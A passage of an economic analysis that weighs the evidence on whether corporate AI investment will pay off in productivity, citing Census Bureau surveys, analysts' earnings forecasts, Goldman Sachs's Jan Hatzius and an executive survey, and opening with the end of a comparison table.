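| Use | It grows even after budgets tighten | It falls once trials end | It has grown all year, at prices that investors may be subsidising |
| Forecasts | Executives' predictions come true | The predicted dates keep slipping | The first are due in early 2029 |

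The evidence on reorganisation is the biggest problem for the optimists, since companies can expect the delayed gains of a J-curve only if they are redesigning how they work. Grundy and Breaux (2026) report in *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* that the Census Bureau now asks firms about training, changes to the way people work and spending on new technology. If firms with flat productivity do more of these things, it would be much easier to believe that their gains are only delayed.

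Profit forecasts do not point to a quick payoff. Apollo found in *No Impact of AI Expected for Corporate Earnings Outside Tech* that analysts had raised their expectations for the seven largest technology companies and left those for the rest of the index basically unchanged. Such forecasts usually look only a few years ahead, so they are evidence against a gain by 2028 but little evidence about 2035.

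Jan Hatzius, Goldman Sachs's chief economist, still expects the investment to pay off in higher productivity and profits. Lichtenberg reports Hatzius's finding that, outside manufacturing, employment grows more slowly in American industries where more firms use AI. If AI were letting those firms do the same work with fewer people, their revenue per worker should be rising, but it is flat in Slok's figures for large companies. The industries may have slowed for other reasons, or the effect may still be too small to show.

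For customer service and programming, the evidence suggests that returns are delayed rather than absent. Researchers have measured gains inside those jobs, but the gains can disappear elsewhere in the company before they reach its profits, as when code is written but never released. For most other work, there are too few good measurements to tell.

Executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years, while their employees expected it to add jobs. That productivity gain is less than half a percentage point a year. National productivity growth often varies by more than that for unrelated reasons, so the gain might not show up in official statistics even if every executive were right. Researchers would have a better chance of finding it if they followed companies that reorganised at different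 times, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues did with support agents.
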